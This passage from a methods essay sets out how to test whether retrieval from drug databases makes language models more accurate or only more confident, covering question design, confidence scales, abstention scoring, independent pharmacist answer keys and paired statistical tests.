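The questions should cover well-known facts, obscure facts, drugs approved after the model's training and invented drugs. A test of 1,000 questions could have 400 in each of the first two groups and 100 in each of the others.

Questions about well-known facts measure how much harm retrieval does, since the model has few errors to correct. Questions about obscure facts on older drugs test whether a database fills ordinary gaps in the model's knowledge. Researchers should sort facts into these two groups by an outside measure, such as the number of prescriptions, rather than by the model's own score. If they labelled as obscure whatever the model had just got wrong, the group would include some chance errors, which the model would correct on a second attempt even without a database record.

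For newly approved drugs, questions about doses and interactions are better than questions about what the drug treats, which its name may reveal. The group will probably contain few drugs. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru used 13, so 100 questions would mean about eight per drug, and a model that confuses one drug with another may get all eight wrong. With *m* questions per drug and a correlation ρ between their results, *n* questions carry about as much information as

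*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, the 100 questions are worth about 42.

Invented drugs, with names that avoid the endings of real drug names, are mainly a check on the test itself. The model can't have learned the answers, so it should abstain when given no record and score close to 100% when given the record containing the answer. It also has no basis for distinguishing an invented drug's "true" dose from its altered one, so its confidence should be the same with both. If it isn't, the altered numbers probably look implausible for some other reason.

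A test should report results for the four groups separately. Retrieval will correct nearly every answer about invented drugs, so including those answers in a combined score would make almost any system look excellent.

### Collecting answers and confidence

For each prompt, the model must give a short written answer or "I don't know", along with a confidence score. If it declines to answer, it must still give its best guess and its confidence in that guess, as in the prompt from *I-CALM* (2026). Without the guesses, mean confidence could rise only because the model stopped answering the questions it was unsure about.

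A scale from 0 to 20 is probably better than percentages for recording a model's confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that when six models, including GPT-5.2, rated their confidence on the usual 0–100 scale, they used just three numbers for 78% to 92% of their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. On the 0–20 scale, every model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, though the improvement for GPT-5.2 was slight. The 90% threshold for a high-confidence error corresponds to a score of 18 or more on this scale.

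Whichever confidence scale a test uses, it must be the same with and without retrieval. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three ways of measuring the confidence of five small models and found that the results barely correlated. The models stated at least 90% confidence in 87% of cases, yet they declined to answer more than a quarter of those questions when a wrong answer lost them two points.

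If the developer provides token probabilities, researchers should also record the probability of the correct answer in all six conditions, whatever the model wrote. A difference in that probability between conditions then can't come from the model choosing a different answer.

Abstentions need a score too, because ordinary accuracy rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a rule based on a target confidence *t*: one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. At a target of 80%, a wrong answer costs 4 points, and at 90% it costs 9. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected score from answering is

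*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t* / (1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only when it is more than *t* sure.

Systems that are about equally accurate when they answer can differ widely in how often they abstain. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, gave three commercial retrieval systems 1,000 general-knowledge questions and a set of documents. The systems were 97% to 98% accurate on the questions they answered. The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions, and the systems answered these 17%, 22% and 98% of the time. The researchers work for the company behind the system with the lowest rate, but its lead over the second-lowest was within the margin of error.

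Do Rosario and colleagues penalised every answer to those 18 questions, even the true ones. For medicines, marking truth and support separately would be more informative. An answer can give the right dose from memory but still be misleading if it attributes the dose to a label that doesn't contain it.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt may not help. When Moon raised the stated target from 50% to 90% in prompts that offered "I abstain", average abstention changed by less than one percentage point. Researchers can instead score the same answers afterwards under several different penalties.

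### An answer key from outside the database

If the answer key comes from the same database rows as the retrieved records, a model can score well by copying them, even where the database is wrong. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) compares PrimeKG with prescriptions from 183,950 hospital admissions. It identifies 1,817 listed contraindications that were consistently at odds with what doctors prescribed. Prescribing patterns don't prove an entry wrong, but some entries clearly were. One listed fondaparinux as contraindicated in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous reaction to the blood thinner heparin, although fondaparinux is a standard treatment for it. If PrimeKG were the answer key, a model that correctly called fondaparinux suitable would be marked wrong.

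Wang and colleagues decided against a full pharmacist review of DrugAudit's answer key because software had extracted the answers from official and peer-reviewed records. They chose two automated judges from model families that were not under test, and the judges agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). But both judges used the same answer key, so their agreement couldn't reveal an error in it.

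Two pharmacists should each write an answer key independently, using the current label and a second reference, before they see any model's output. A third can settle disagreements. If good references still conflict, as they often do on drug interactions, the key should omit the question or accept both answers.

An automated judge from another company can then do most of the marking. Its input should include the question, the answer key and the model's answer, but not the record. Software should also remove phrases such as "according to the label" from the answer, because they would reveal that the model had received the record.

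Even a good judge makes enough mistakes to affect the results. Moon's automated judge agreed with human labels on 97% of a random sample of replies, and a simple word-matching program agreed on 84%. Replacing the judge with that program changed the outcome of two of the study's main tests. If a judge makes random mistakes on 3% of answers, about 23 of 400 answers will seem to change between two conditions when they haven't. The pharmacists should therefore check every answer that seems to have changed, and a random sample of the rest.

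Testers should also mark by hand any answer on which the judge's verdict is unreadable. In a rehearsal, Do Rosario and colleagues found that their program for detecting abstentions was failing without warning, which would have caused every "I don't know" to be scored as wrong.

The pharmacists' time is likely to be the main expense, since running the models is cheap. Do Rosario and colleagues collected and marked 12,000 answers for under $900. A thousand questions in six conditions, plus a second run with no record, would take 7,000 answers per model, though each answer would cost more with longer records or models that reason at length.

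### Corrected and spoiled answers

Suppose a model gets 280 of the 400 well-known questions right with no record and 300 with the record that contains the answer. Comparing its two answers to each question shows how the gain came about.

| | Right with the record | Wrong with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Right with no record | 260 | 20 |
| Wrong with no record | 40 | 80 |

The record corrected 40 answers and spoiled 20, for a net gain of 5 percentage points. McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain this. It uses only the 60 answers that changed. If the record made no difference, about 30 should have changed in each direction. The test statistic is

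χ² = (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400 / 60 = 6.67

This gives a *p* value of about 0.01, so a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 100 tests. A more cautious version subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives a statistic of 6.02 and a *p* value of 0.014. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes software that applies this correction and switches to an exact calculation when fewer than 25 answers change.

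The number of spoiled answers matters as much as the net gain. A record that corrected 110 answers and spoiled 90 would also raise accuracy by 5 points, but χ² would be only 2.00 (*p* = 0.16).

Pairing also makes the test more sensitive. If researchers compared 70% with 75% as if the scores came from unrelated sets of questions, *p* would be 0.11, and they might dismiss a real gain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons for this reason. He also recommends allowing for questions that come in groups. In one reading test, doing so tripled the standard error. Questions about medicines are grouped by drug, but McNemar's test treats every question as independent. If many questions share a drug, researchers should estimate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling the drugs, keeping each drug's questions together.

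Some answers will change even without a record, because models vary from run to run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) checks for this with a null test that compares two samples from the same model. Here, the second run without a record allows the same comparison. If 12 answers went from right to wrong between the two no-record runs, the record would probably have caused only about 8 of the 20 spoiled answers.

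Comparing each of the other five conditions with the no-record condition creates five chances of a false positive. Under Holm's correction, a common safeguard against this, the smallest of the five *p* values must be below 0.01 to count as significant, so 0.014 would fail. Researchers should therefore name one main comparison in advance, between the record that contains the answer and no record, and apply the correction to the other four.

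### Confidence in answers that stay wrong

Researchers can look for unearned confidence in the 80 questions that the model got wrong both times. If its mean confidence in those answers rose from 70% to 85%, the record made the model more confident without making it more accurate on those questions. Comparing confidence in all 120 wrong answers without the record to confidence in all 100 with it would be less clear, because the two sets contain different questions. Researchers should also report confidence in the 20 answers that the record spoiled, since a pharmacist is least likely to catch those errors if the model is confident in them.

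Measuring calibration over all 400 answers needs more care, because expected calibration error (ECE) is noisy in small samples. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and every answer has about an 80% chance of being right. With 400 answers in ten bins of 40, the share of right answers in a typical bin will differ from 80% by about 5 percentage points by chance. ECE ignores the direction of these differences, so they don't cancel out, and the model's ECE is about 0.05 instead of zero. With 100 answers in ten bins, it is about 0.10. A group of 100 questions could therefore seem to have twice the calibration error of a group of 400 when both are perfectly calibrated.

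*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) gives a corrected version that subtracts an estimate of this excess. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the estimated error can also be too low, and that adding bins doesn't always help. The type of bin also matters. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), the median ECE of Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.073 with bins of equal width and 0.123 with bins that held equal numbers of answers. Researchers should fix the bins in advance and also report the Brier score and Δ, which don't use bins.

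A confidence measure can also have a low ECE but still be poor at ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found an ECE of 0.03 for stated confidence and 0.07 for a measure based on how often ten repeated answers agreed. But the agreement measure had twice the resolution and the better Brier score (0.15 against 0.17).

### Error rate at a fixed share answered

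A model can also lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. Suppose that with no record it answers all 400 questions and gets 120 wrong (30%), while given records that don't address the questions, it answers 320 and gets 48 wrong (15%). If only 48 of its 320 most confident answers with no record were wrong, a user could have had the same 15% error rate by ignoring the 80 least confident answers.

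*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same share of questions answered. In each condition, researchers can rank all 400 answers, including best guesses, by confidence, then keep the top 80% and count the errors. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports error rates at both 80% and 90%. Researchers also need a rule for tied scores, because if a model gives its top score to 68% of its answers, the scores can't identify the best half of them. The simplest rule is to break ties at random many times and average the results.

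### Deciding in advance what the results would mean

With this many measures, researchers could find some support for almost any conclusion, so they should publish their decision rules before collecting answers. A margin of 5 points is realistic for a group of 400 questions. If about 60 answers change, a true gain of that size would be statistically significant roughly three times in four.

Accuracy has risen if the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy with the answering record is entirely above zero, as in the worked example, where it runs from about 1 to 9 points. Accuracy has not risen if the interval's lower end is zero or below and its upper end is under 5 points.

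Unearned confidence is present if, in any condition except the altered record, Δ is at least 5 points, its interval is above zero, and mean confidence ends up higher than accuracy. The last requirement avoids counting a rise in confidence as unearned when it only corrects a model's initial underconfidence. Unearned confidence is absent if the upper end of the interval for Δ is below 5 points in all of those conditions. Any other result is undecided and requires more test questions.

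| | No unearned confidence | Unearned confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises | More reliable | Both |
| Accuracy does not rise | No benefit | Only more confident |

The test should give a separate conclusion for each group of questions, because a single conclusion would mislead if a database made a model more reliable on obscure drugs but only more confident on familiar ones. Each conclusion should be reported alongside the number of high-confidence errors the model made with the altered record, since how much those errors matter depends on how often the database is wrong.

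These rules work badly for a model that is almost certain of everything. If its mean confidence is 97% with no record, confidence can rise by at most 3 points, so Δ can reach 5 only if accuracy falls. Researchers can check for this problem by adding 10 points to every confidence score in a copy of the no-record results, capped at 100%. If the rules don't classify the copy as "only more confident", stated confidence is too close to 100% for the test to work. Token probabilities may leave more room to detect a change.

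The exam-question results from Ozaki and colleagues show how the rules would classify real models, if their irrelevant documents stand in for another drug's record. Qwen2.5 14B gained accuracy from the supporting document and no unearned confidence from the irrelevant ones, so it would count as more reliable. Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5 72B also gained accuracy, but irrelevant documents made them much more overconfident, so they would count as "both".
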